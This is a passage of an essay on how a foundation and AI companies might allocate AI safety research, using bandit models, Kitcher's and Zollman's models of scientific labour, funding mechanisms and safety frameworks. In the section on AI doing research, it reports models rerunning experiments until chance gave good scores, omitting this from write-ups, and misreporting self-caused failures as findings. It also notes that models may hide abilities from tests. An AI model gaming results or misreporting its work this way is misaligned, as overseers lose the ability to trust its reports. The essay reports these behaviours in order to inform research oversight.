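The new agenda pays 0.20 on average (0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10), so the trial costs 0.10 compared with staying put. In every later round, there is a 20% chance that the foundation is using an agenda that pays 0.30 more, which is worth 0.06 on average. Over N rounds, the net gain is

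0.06 × (N − 1) − 0.10

This is positive from three rounds on, even though the new agenda will probably turn out to be worse.

Real trials are often inconclusive. If half of them reveal nothing and the foundation returns to the established agenda after those, the gain falls to 0.03 per later round, and the trial is worthwhile only if there are at least five rounds.

| Rounds in total | Total payoff without a trial | With a trial that always informs | With a trial that informs half the time |
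|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 3.44 | 3.17 |

Decision theorists call the 0.06 the value of information. It comes entirely from the chance that the result will change what the foundation does. If the new agenda could yield 0.25 at best, a trial would be just as informative but worth nothing, because the foundation would stay with the established agenda whatever the result. Before paying for a trial, a funder should therefore write down which result would make it switch.

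The number of rounds is usually unknown. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins solved a version of the problem in which the value of a payoff shrinks by a constant factor each round, as when there is always the same chance of another round. The Gittins index of an option is the sure payment per round that would make the gambler equally happy to take it forever or to play the option with the right to switch to the payment later. The best policy is always to play the option with the highest index. Each index depends only on its own option, so the gambler doesn't have to compare every possible sequence of plays across all the machines.

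For the new agenda, the index works out as

index = (0.2 − 0.08β) / (1 − 0.8β)

If each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the new agenda's index is 0.46, compared with 0.30 for the established agenda, so the foundation should try the new one. If the chance is only 50%, the new agenda's index falls to 0.27 and the foundation should stay with the established one. The break-even chance is 62.5%.

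Gittins' result holds only if trying one option reveals nothing about the others and unused options stay the same. Research agendas often violate both conditions. Many share assumptions, so work on one can reveal something about the others, and a team without funding may break up.

### Do short timelines favour commitment?

In the example, the prospect of dangerous AI arriving soon justifies ending exploration and backing the best current approach only when fewer than three rounds are left, or fewer than five if trials are often inconclusive. A round is the length of one trial, which need not be a year. If dangerous AI is two years away and a trial takes a year, the foundation should stay with the established agenda. If a trial takes three months, the foundation has eight rounds, and the trial is worth running even if half of all trials reveal nothing.

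Christiano forecasts about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If that chance stayed the same every year, each year would have about a 67% chance of passing without superintelligence. That is slightly above the break-even point, so a one-year trial would be barely worth running if it always gave an answer, and not worth running if it gave one only half the time. A six-month trial would be worth running in both cases.

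Uncertainty about timelines also favours exploring. If the foundation is 90% sure that it has only two rounds but thinks there is a 10% chance of ten, the trial has an expected gain of 0.9 × (−0.04) + 0.1 × 0.44, or 0.008. The gain is positive because a wasted trial loses little, while a good discovery improves every later round. But it is tiny, and it would disappear if the foundation thought its work mattered much more in the world where AI arrives early.

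Unlike the gambler, the field can try several approaches at once, as the Air Force could with its prototypes. A tight deadline is therefore a reason to run short trials in parallel and drop those that can't finish in time.

AE Studio, a software consultancy, had planned to spend its profits on brain-computer interfaces, partly so that people could become intelligent enough to solve alignment. When it came to expect powerful AI sooner, it moved into alignment research directly. It chose to explore neglected agendas rather than commit to a leading one.

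### The case for neglected approaches

AE Studio argues that researchers have explored only a small part of a vast range of plausible directions. The leading agendas may be local maxima, meaning that any small change makes them worse even though a very different approach would work much better. Researchers who only refine a leading agenda would never find that approach.

Its own list has ten ideas, which it calls first-pass guesses. One is to study how the brain produces empathy and build something similar into AI. Another is to train AI on signals from people's brains as well as on their ratings. It also suggests lobbying governments to fund alignment research, and offered small prizes for other people's neglected ideas. As a sign that newcomers can contribute, it points out that two of its engineers with no background in alignment won the best paper award at a 2022 workshop on machine learning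 safety.

To support its case, AE Studio calculates that if 100 neglected approaches each have an independent 1% chance of being crucial to progress, the chance that at least one is crucial is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 1,000 approaches, the chance is over 99%.

The company presents this as a highly simplified model, and the result depends heavily on the approaches being independent of each other. If there is an 80% chance of a common obstacle that defeats every neglected approach, the chance that at least one is crucial can't exceed 20%, however many people try.

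Somebody also has to recognise the approach that works. On average, one of the 100 approaches will work. If reviewers wrongly approve one failure in twenty, as in the example based on Worley's objection, they will also approve about five that don't.

The local-maximum argument is stronger than the arithmetic because it requires only a few trials, rather than 100 independent chances. Those trials must be different enough from mainstream approaches to reveal something that refining those approaches can't. Offering prizes for ideas and then briefly testing the best few is a cheap way to run such trials.

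### Trials that mislead and trials that kill

A slot machine's past payoffs are good evidence of its future ones, but a safety technique's past results are less reliable, because tests on present AI systems may not reveal how the technique will fail on stronger ones.

Suppose that, in the worked example, a good new agenda always passes its trial and a bad one passes half the time, because present systems are too weak to expose its flaw. After a pass, the chance that the new agenda is good is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one in three. Its average payoff is then 0.27, still below the established agenda's 0.30. The foundation would stay with the established agenda whether the new one passed or failed, so the trial is worthless however many rounds are left. The trial is useful only if a bad agenda passes less than 37.5% of the time.

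A trial that misleads a foundation is much worse than an inconclusive one, which the foundation can at least recognise as inconclusive. More time for testing won't help until the tests are hard enough.

A trial can also cause the catastrophe it was supposed to help prevent. Over ten rounds, the trial in the example gains 0.44. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, the trial is worth running only if it has less than about a 1 in 2,300 chance of causing one. The upper confidence bound method is dangerous here because it favours whatever people understand least. That makes sense when choosing which ideas to study in a contained setting, but a company choosing a safeguard for a powerful system should instead judge each one by how badly it might plausibly perform.

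### How nuclear power settled on one reactor

Research agendas also improve as people work on them. Suppose agenda A yields 0.30 in its first round and 0.03 more in each further round it is funded. Agenda B starts at 0.25 but improves by 0.05 a round. Over ten rounds, B would yield 4.75 in total and A only 4.35. But a funder who always backs whichever agenda yields more now will never choose B. After five rounds of funding A, the gap between them will have grown from 0.05 to 0.20. A single trial of B wouldn't help, because the funder would learn only that B yields 0.25.

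Nuclear power may have developed in this way. Klinger and colleagues take the case from a 1990 study by the economist Robin Cowan. The US Navy chose a compact submarine reactor cooled by ordinary water, known as light water. American manufacturers then built power stations using the technology they already knew. Britain and France had begun with gas-cooled reactors and Canada with heavy water. France switched to light water around 1970, and most of the world's power reactors now use it.

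Klinger and colleagues explain that a design's lead can sustain itself. Once the design spreads, people train to work with it and build equipment that fits it, which makes it more attractive to the next buyer.

The Navy's choice shows how one customer with an urgent and unusual need can decide which technology everyone uses later. The choice wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the Navy needed a submarine reactor quickly and got one. Nobody can measure how much the world lost, because no other design received the same investment.

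AI companies may be in the Navy's position. They need techniques that make today's products behave well, and they have invested heavily in a standard training recipe that does this. Each further year of investment makes alternatives such as Scientist AI look less competitive, even if they would be a safer basis for superintelligence. The foundation should judge a young agenda by how fast it is improving as well as by how well it works now.

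### If only the final choice counts

The gambler collects winnings after every play. In AI safety, most of the payoff may come at the end, when somebody builds a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and has to rely on some approach to control it. If so, the problem is to identify the best approach by then, and a poor result along the way wastes only the money and time spent on it.

This favours longer exploration. If only the last round counts in the worked example, an earlier trial no longer reduces the total payoff by 0.10. A trial is then worth making if there are at least two rounds, rather than three. If half of all trials are inconclusive, the minimum falls from five rounds to two. Suppose the foundation can also try a new agenda in each round before the last, each with the same independent 20% chance of being good. Its expected final payoff is 0.36 after one trial, 0.50 after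 five and 0.57 after ten.

The best way to divide the trials also changes. The upper confidence bound method eventually gives most of them to the leader, which leaves the gambler with little information about the runner-up. A better method for this problem, called sequential halving, tries every option equally often, drops the worse half and repeats. With eight agendas and 24 trials, each agenda gets one trial, the best four then get two more each, and the last two get four more each. Slow starters like agenda B would be dropped early, so the foundation would have to make exceptions for them.

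Safety techniques already prevent some harm today, so part of the payoff comes before the end. The winning approach also needs time to mature and spread. If dangerous AI is five years away, and developing the winner and getting companies to adopt it takes three years, the foundation has to choose within two years. This is the best argument that short timelines favour commitment, and it is strongest for agendas that take years to mature.

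### Whether AI can do the exploring

If AI systems could do the research themselves, the foundation could run many more trials in the time it has. The evidence so far suggests that they speed up well-defined work but are much weaker at finding new approaches.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from METR, a group that measures AI abilities, describes a pilot in which participants tried to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If safety trials sped up by as much, a period long enough for two rounds would fit 3.6, enough to make the trial in the worked example worthwhile. But the same tools also speed up work on more powerful AI. If dangerous AI arrives 1.8 times sooner as a result,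 the foundation will again have time for only two rounds.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop, though the workshop accepts 70% of submissions. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has said that Claude can handle the incremental work between major shifts in method, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. That would help greatly in refining an existing agenda, but a foundation worried about local maxima also needs the major shifts.

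Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could invent a new training method, giving each model 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

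Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate their results. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats. Two newer models failed to match the human method even though they had probably seen it during training, so carrying out an idea was an obstacle as well as coming up with one.

The AI company Prime Intellect got a similar result in its tests, where the models also had no internet access. Some models did much better than others, but none produced a fundamentally new method, and the components that worked best all resembled published ones.

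Epoch AI also tried models on its own staff's work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

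These results may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have. For now, AI researchers could make exploration worse if nobody checks them. In the worked example, a trial was worthless once bad agendas passed more than 37.5% of the time, and a researcher who repeats an experiment until it succeeds could easily push the rate above that.

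The foundation would do better to let people supply the unusual ideas, have AI systems do the well-defined parts of each trial, and pay people to check the results. This checking limits the savings. If it makes up a quarter of a trial's cost, AI can cut that cost by at most three quarters, even if AI does everything else for free.

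## Keeping a minority approach funded, and knowing when to stop

The foundation can keep exploring an approach only while somebody is working on it. But researchers choose their own projects, and if each sensibly picks the approach most likely to work, nobody may be left to try the others.

### Why sensible researchers crowd together

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagined a group of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so everyone uses them, and the group still hasn't found the structure.

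In his model, a method's chance of success rises with the number of people, n, who work on it:

chance of success = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that the method would work with unlimited staff, and k measures how much each extra person helps. The foundation's ten-unit budget used the same kind of curve. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the group's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

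Suppose there are 20 chemists, p is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building, and k is 0.2 for both.

| Chemists on X-rays and models | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 49% |
| 14 and 6 | 68% |
| 11 and 9 | 70% |

The group does best when nine people build models, but no chemist has a reason to be one of the nine. A chemist working alone would have a 9% chance with X-rays and a 5% chance with models. One who prefers to join the stronger team will also choose X-rays, because everyone else is already using them.

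Ambition can correct this. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being the discoverer. With all 20 chemists on X-rays, each has a 2.5% chance of the prize. The first to switch to models would have a 5.4% chance, because nobody else would be using that method. Others follow until 14 are using X-rays and six are building models, when nobody gains by switching. The group's chance of success is then almost as high as it can be.

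Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that science already has a reward of this kind. Under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, and a rival a week behind gets almost none. A second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, so it makes sense to reward people for raising the chance of a first one, even if this seems unfair to the rival. Strevens's *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) examines how the rule can go wrong.

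Credit may not spread AI safety researchers out in this way. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. If nobody can tell whether an alignment method would control a superintelligence, nobody can give credit for finding one that does, and researchers will compete for jobs and grants in whatever is already popular.

The other reason is that some methods need a critical mass of researchers. Suppose there are 100 researchers, and each method needs 30 people to reach its full chance of success, which is 50% for the favourite and 30% for its rival. In Kitcher's version, a method with only a few people has almost no chance of success. If everyone works on the favourite, each has a 0.5% chance of winning the prize, and one person who switched to the rival alone would have only a 0.1% chance. But if seven people switched together, each would have a 0.6% chance, and others would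 then have a reason to join them. With at least 30 people on each method, the group's chance of success would be 80% instead of 50%.

Kitcher's remedy is to have laboratory heads who can take their whole team with them. The foundation could do the same by funding seven people at once to work on a neglected agenda, rather than one at a time.

### When sharing results misleads a group

Researchers can also abandon the better method because they share their results. Kevin Zollman (2007) found this in computer simulations. Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain his model with doctors choosing between two drugs:

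1. Drug A works for 50% of patients, and every doctor knows this. Drug B works for 50.1%, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A.
2. Each doctor starts with a random belief about how likely B is to be better, and prescribes whichever drug looks better.
3. In each round, every doctor treats 1,000 patients, then looks at the results along with those of the colleagues they are in touch with.
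4. The doctors revise their beliefs using the standard rule of probability and choose again.
5. The simulation ends when they have all chosen A, or when they are all nearly certain that B is better.

Once everyone prescribes A, nobody collects more data on B, so the doctors never discover that B is better. If every doctor sees every result, one unlucky run for B can lead them all to abandon it at once. If they are arranged in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, some of them will probably not see the bad results, keep prescribing B and eventually persuade the rest. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections were right more often but took longer to agree.

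Rosenstock and her co-authors ran the simulation with a wider range of numbers, and the ring's advantage mostly disappeared. With ten doctors, its lead fell below two percentage points when B worked for 51% of patients, and to nothing at 52.5%. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the ring was always right and the fully connected group was right 99.1% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group. Fewer connections helped much only when there were few researchers, little data in each round and hardly any difference between the options.

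Parts of AI safety may well be like that. Some agendas have fewer than five people, and their experiments rarely distinguish a good technique from a slightly worse one. But it would be strange to make researchers share less when they already have so little data. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer to have some people keep testing the option that looks worse and to require a minimum amount of evidence before researchers reject a theory, and a funder can pay for both.

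The best-known real example of Zollman's effect is also doubtful. In 1954 a gastroenterologist called Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. According to the usual story, this widely read study made doctors give up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that the idea was right. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature of the decade before Palmer's study and found that doctors had already abandoned the bacterial explanation.

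They had understandable reasons. Early supporters of the idea had blamed the wrong bacteria, and other researchers couldn't repeat their findings. Surgeons also had an operation that reduced stomach acid and seemed to work. So a correct idea can look hopeless because its first versions were wrong and its rival is good enough for now. That could easily happen in AI safety, where the standard training recipe already makes today's products behave fairly well.

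In all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss, a group needs some disagreement for a while before it settles. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the point to teams of all kinds. But the disagreement has to end, and simulated researchers who are both very stubborn and poorly informed about each other's work may never agree on the better method.

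### Ways to pay for a minority

A committee that funds whatever most of its members like will turn down an agenda that one expert loves and four doubt. Funders can avoid this in several ways.

Some funders give individuals their own budgets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 "Speculators", who can each approve roughly $400,000 to $500,000 in quick grants, according to Manifund. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. A grant from one Speculator also guarantees the project a place in the fund's next main round, which favours projects that one evaluator strongly supports over those that everybody mildly likes. The evaluators' recommendations aren't final, and in 2026 the organisers declined to forward some of the grants they had recommended.

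Lightcone Commons lets invited "direct grantors" pay a project immediately and recover the money from whatever the next round awards that project. A grantor who keeps backing projects nobody else likes will presumably run out of money. This is a sensible check on bad judgement, but it also discourages the unpopular grants that such budgets are supposed to allow.

Funders outside AI have tried Krakovna's idea of a lottery among good proposals. By 2018 New Zealand's Health Research Council and the Volkswagen Foundation were using partial lotteries for riskier, more exploratory research, according to *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies* (2018). A lottery should reduce the time applicants spend polishing proposals, since more proposals qualify and none is sure to win.

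A donor can also reserve money for one neglected topic. The Corrigibility Research Fund pays for work on AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. It gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, and has awarded another $75,000 in prizes for existing work. The prizes work somewhat like the reward in Kitcher's model, but on a very small scale.

Public bodies can support work that has no obvious donor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. One of the project's research agendas, *Learning Theory*, lists questions on which AISI knows of no earlier work. One draws on the learning-theoretic agenda, which is among the smallest in Arb Research's review. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the project's backers, so it isn't entirely independent of the industry.

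A minority approach often begins with an individual on a small grant, so small funders matter, and they can shut down. The Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, typically of $10,000 to $150,000. It made 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its managers said this was partly because their institution made it hard to fund individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy.

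### Two large funders or one twice the size

In July 2026 Lewars, the donor adviser, asked whether it would be better in 2027 to have one Coefficient Giving twice its present size or two of the present size, and he chose two.

His main worry is that a single programme officer can decide whether a grantee survives. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. Every officer has blind spots, and people in separate organisations are less likely to share them than people in one office. A scandal at a dominant funder would also hurt the whole field, as the collapse of FTX did on a smaller scale. An organisation that handles $100 million grants is also unlikely to be good at $100,000 ones, which need quicker decisions and more tolerance for risk.

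Lewars also doubts that existing funders could grow fast enough. Coefficient and GiveWell, which mostly funds global health, together gave away about $1.4 billion in 2025. If a large grantmaker can at most double its giving in a year, they could give away $2.8 billion in 2026, far less than the $37 billion that AI fortunes might supply.

He admits that new funders would compete for the few experienced grantmakers, make worse decisions at first and sometimes pay for the same thing twice. If they all hired people with the same views, they would add little variety.

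The most serious objection is the unilateralist's curse, because a harmful project needs to win over only the most optimistic funder. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of seeing the merit in an unusual but good project, and a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful one. If they judge independently, the chances that each project gets money are:

| Funders | Good project, one approval needed | Harmful project, one approval needed | Good project, two approvals needed | Harmful project, two approvals needed |
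|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | – | – |
| 2 | 51% | 10% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% | 47% | 2.3% |
| 15 | 99.5% | 54% | 96% | 17% |

Lewars replies that the curse is an argument against having hundreds of funders, and that he wants only a handful. He expects fewer than fifteen of comparable size, because there isn't enough money for more. A lone funder can misjudge a project too, and has no equal to talk it out of the mistake. He also points out that the paper on the curse suggests that people who could act alone should share information and give weight to what the others think, rather than recommending a single decision-maker.

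The invented numbers support him only if the funders talk to each other. If fifteen funders each act alone, it is more likely than not that at least one of them will back the harmful project. But five funders who require a second approval would back more good projects and fewer harmful ones than a single funder would. With only two funders, as in his example, that rule would block nearly all the harmful projects but also most of the good ones.

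So funders should ask for a second approval only when a project could do serious harm, for instance by speeding up dangerous capabilities. If the worst outcome is two wasted salaries, one enthusiast should be enough. This depends on funders making different mistakes, which they won't if they hire from the same small circle.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tried a weaker version in 2026. It asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute, but gave the organisations no veto.

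### When companies hire the researchers

A minority approach can die out even with willing funders if its researchers take other jobs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research moving into AI companies and well-funded non-profits. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models.

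Research at companies has its own limits. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff went through papers looking for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Researchers may not want to spend months on something that might never be cleared for publication. Some people in the field also worry that as models improve, companies will need more and more people to make products safe, leaving fewer to study problems that might appear only in much more capable systems. AI assistants could add to this if researchers drift towards whatever the assistants do well.

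The evidence for this worry is mostly anecdotal, and nobody seems to have counted how many researchers changed topic after joining a company. The size of iterative alignment, whose staff mostly work in product teams, is at least consistent with it. But an agenda that fits a company's needs may get far more computing power there than a foundation could offer.

An agenda that depends on one employer can also shrink quickly. Google DeepMind, for example, has pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability. The foundation should ask how many of an agenda's researchers work for the same company. It can't match company salaries for everyone, but it can offer a few people several years of pay, access to computing power and the freedom to publish whatever they find.

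### How a failed programme survives

Funding that protects a promising minority approach can also protect one that has failed, even if everyone is honest. Researchers have little reason to publish negative results or check each other's work. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the credit rule Strevens defends makes this worse, because it rewards being first and someone who repeats an experiment can't be first. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is very small and only one person coded it, but the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check is unlikely to be above 28%.

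Funding also attracts people, which makes a field look healthy. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about this in a 2024 paper on the appeal of mechanistic interpretability: "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A growing number of students and papers shows little more than that somebody is paying for the work.

Enthusiasts may also read too much into their results. Transformer cites researchers who compare studies of scheming AI with ape-language studies from fifty years ago. They note that a small, close-knit group writes most of the papers on scheming. These researchers want stricter evidence because they take the risk seriously.

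A funder could look for these signs:

- The team misses a target, replaces it with an easier one and reports progress.
- The technique works on examples the team chose and on few others.
- Nobody outside the team's circle has reproduced the main result.
- The only reviewers are people whose own jobs depend on the programme.
- New papers mostly repair problems that earlier papers in the programme created.

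A young programme may show one or two of these and still be sound. If most of them persist for several years, the foundation should assume the programme has failed unless the team can show otherwise.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Failure is much easier to recognise if everyone agreed beforehand what would count as one. Before paying for research on debate, for instance, a foundation and the research team could agree that human judges who hear two AIs argue should answer hard questions correctly more often than judges who don't. They would set the margin and the deadline, have someone else choose the questions, and write down what happens if the team misses the target.

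One missed target is weak evidence that a research agenda is bad. Suppose a good agenda meets its yearly target 60% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, and the foundation stops any agenda that misses all of its first few targets.

| Targets missed before stopping | Good agendas stopped by mistake | Bad agendas stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | 16% | 64% |
| 3 | 6% | 51% |

If one in five new agendas is good, an agenda that has missed its first two targets has about a 6% chance of being good. Stopping its funding at that point seems reasonable, but the foundation would still drop about one in six good agendas.

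Kitcher gives two historical cases that show how hard it is to decide when to give up on a minority approach. In the 1790s Joseph Priestley went on defending phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release, after nearly every other chemist had given it up. In the 1920s and 1930s Alexander du Toit defended continental drift, although geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move a continent. Priestley was wrong and du Toit was right, but both held out against what looked like strong evidence. Kitcher thinks it was good for science that each of them carried on, and it took only a few people to keep each idea alive.

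The foundation can copy this by keeping a small reserve when it stops an agenda. A ten-person team at $500,000 a person costs $5 million a year, while a reserve of one researcher and a well-organised archive might cost $600,000. If rebuilding the team from nothing would cost an extra $10 million, the reserve is worth paying for when the chance that the foundation will want the agenda back is above 6% a year. A reserve also makes it easier to reverse a mistaken decision to stop, so the foundation can stop agendas sooner.

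The archive should hold the code, the data, the failed experiments and an honest account of why the work ended. As the ulcer case shows, that account needs to distinguish a bad idea from a good idea whose first version was bad. It should also list what would justify starting again, such as cheaper computing or a new kind of model, and the remaining researcher should check for these changes once a year. If nothing has changed after several years, the foundation can close the reserve too and keep only the archive.

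When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it set aside about $2.8 million, mostly for existing applicants, passed their live applications to Lightcone Commons, and gave about $0.9 million to a successor. But its last written grant report covers the period up to March 2024, so the successor has little information about why the fund made its later choices.

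## What AI companies should do alike and what differently

An AI company's safety lead has more reason than a foundation to copy what works elsewhere. A company that picks the wrong safeguard may release a dangerous system, while a foundation that backs the wrong research agenda usually loses only money and time. AI companies have already copied a lot, and most of their safety frameworks share one design. The company names dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them, and adds safeguards when a model reaches a threshold.

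### Twelve frameworks, one design

METR proposed this kind of framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
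|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the trained model from theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The companies also list similar dangers. The most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

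The details differ more than the table suggests. For example, OpenAI's "high" threshold for biological weapons is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's is based on how much extra harm to expect compared with a world without generative AI. The same model could therefore cross one threshold and not the other. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores, while most other companies don't.

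All three leading companies have changed their approaches since then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows the design in use a month later. Anthropic treated the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones, and released it with the extra biological safeguards already used on two other models.

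*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. The company kept using the framework's thresholds in the meantime. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave Astra its first "critical" rating for hacking ability, which meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards.

Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of assessments by a campaigning non-profit, credits the company with these changes but accuses it of backsliding on its commitments to pause. The institute could not tell who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, has the power to halt a release.

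The companies may now be converging on a second design, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, with full safety cases as a later goal. Anthropic's August report already has much the same form, with eight numbered claims about the risk from misaligned models. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required an internal body to approve a safety case before the general release of any model that had reached one of the framework's thresholds.

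### Learning from rivals

The best evidence that companies could gain by copying each other comes from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%.

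They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

The largest gap is in governance, and it is probably the easiest to close because other industries developed most of the methods long ago. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies do not need to test rival approaches to learn whether an auditor is useful. Once one company makes such a commitment, the others will also find it harder to call the commitment impractical.

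These scores measure what companies wrote down. A company can score well and break its promises, or have good practices that it never put in its framework. Vague wording makes it hard to check whether companies keep their promises. Most used "may consider" or similar phrases about important steps such as pausing development. Several also measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

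The companies behind the twelve similar frameworks started from the same proposal and made their promises at the same summit, so the frameworks shouldn't be counted as twelve independent discoveries. Since then, the European Union has asked for measurable risk tiers in its code of practice, and California has passed a law requiring large developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds. As with the nine AI judges whose errors overlapped, the companies' agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. It shows that the design is practical, but not that it would prevent a catastrophe.

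The frameworks also have the same gaps. Most of the companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. To address loss of control, the companies mostly described research they hoped to do. A company that copied all its rivals' best practices would still have little protection against a danger that none of them had listed.

### The objection from MIRI

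Collman, Rogero and Brewer, three researchers at MIRI, think the whole design rests on unjustified confidence. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, gives their own views rather than the institute's. It compares AI development to walking into a minefield, where companies try to avoid the mines they can detect, do less to improve their detectors, and make almost no allowance for mines they can't detect.

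They argue that nobody can list every danger from a system that may behave in ways people have never seen. They also argue that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may not have drawn the ability out or the model may have hidden it. A company that guards only against listed dangers, and only after a positive test, is therefore ignoring an unknown amount of risk. They conclude that it should estimate the total risk, including the risk from whatever it has missed, and stop if this exceeds the expected benefits.

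None of the five frameworks that Collman and his co-authors examined required such an estimate. Anthropic's, for instance, left out highly persuasive AI because the company didn't yet understand it well enough. Yet Anthropic also promised a compelling case that no danger outside its tests posed a substantial risk. Collman and his co-authors see a contradiction, since poor understanding of a danger is no evidence that it is small.

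They reviewed frameworks written between December 2023 and March 2025, and Anthropic has since partly answered the objection. In its August 2026 report, the company argues that its list of dangers is sufficient and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It also acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. But it states these main claims in words such as "unlikely", which will mean different things to different readers.

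Collman and colleagues accept that an estimate of total risk would be partly a guess. They still want a number, because outsiders can criticise it and the company can revise it. This seems right, as long as nobody treats a low estimate as permission to go ahead. A safety lead can accept their criticism without sharing their view that superintelligence would most likely lead to disaster, since Stelling and colleagues found the same gaps using ordinary risk management.

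One company could publish such an estimate while the others kept only their thresholds. This experiment would require few resources, and the other companies could see whether the estimate ever changed a decision.

### Two ways to tell a model how to behave

Companies differ more in the documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution.

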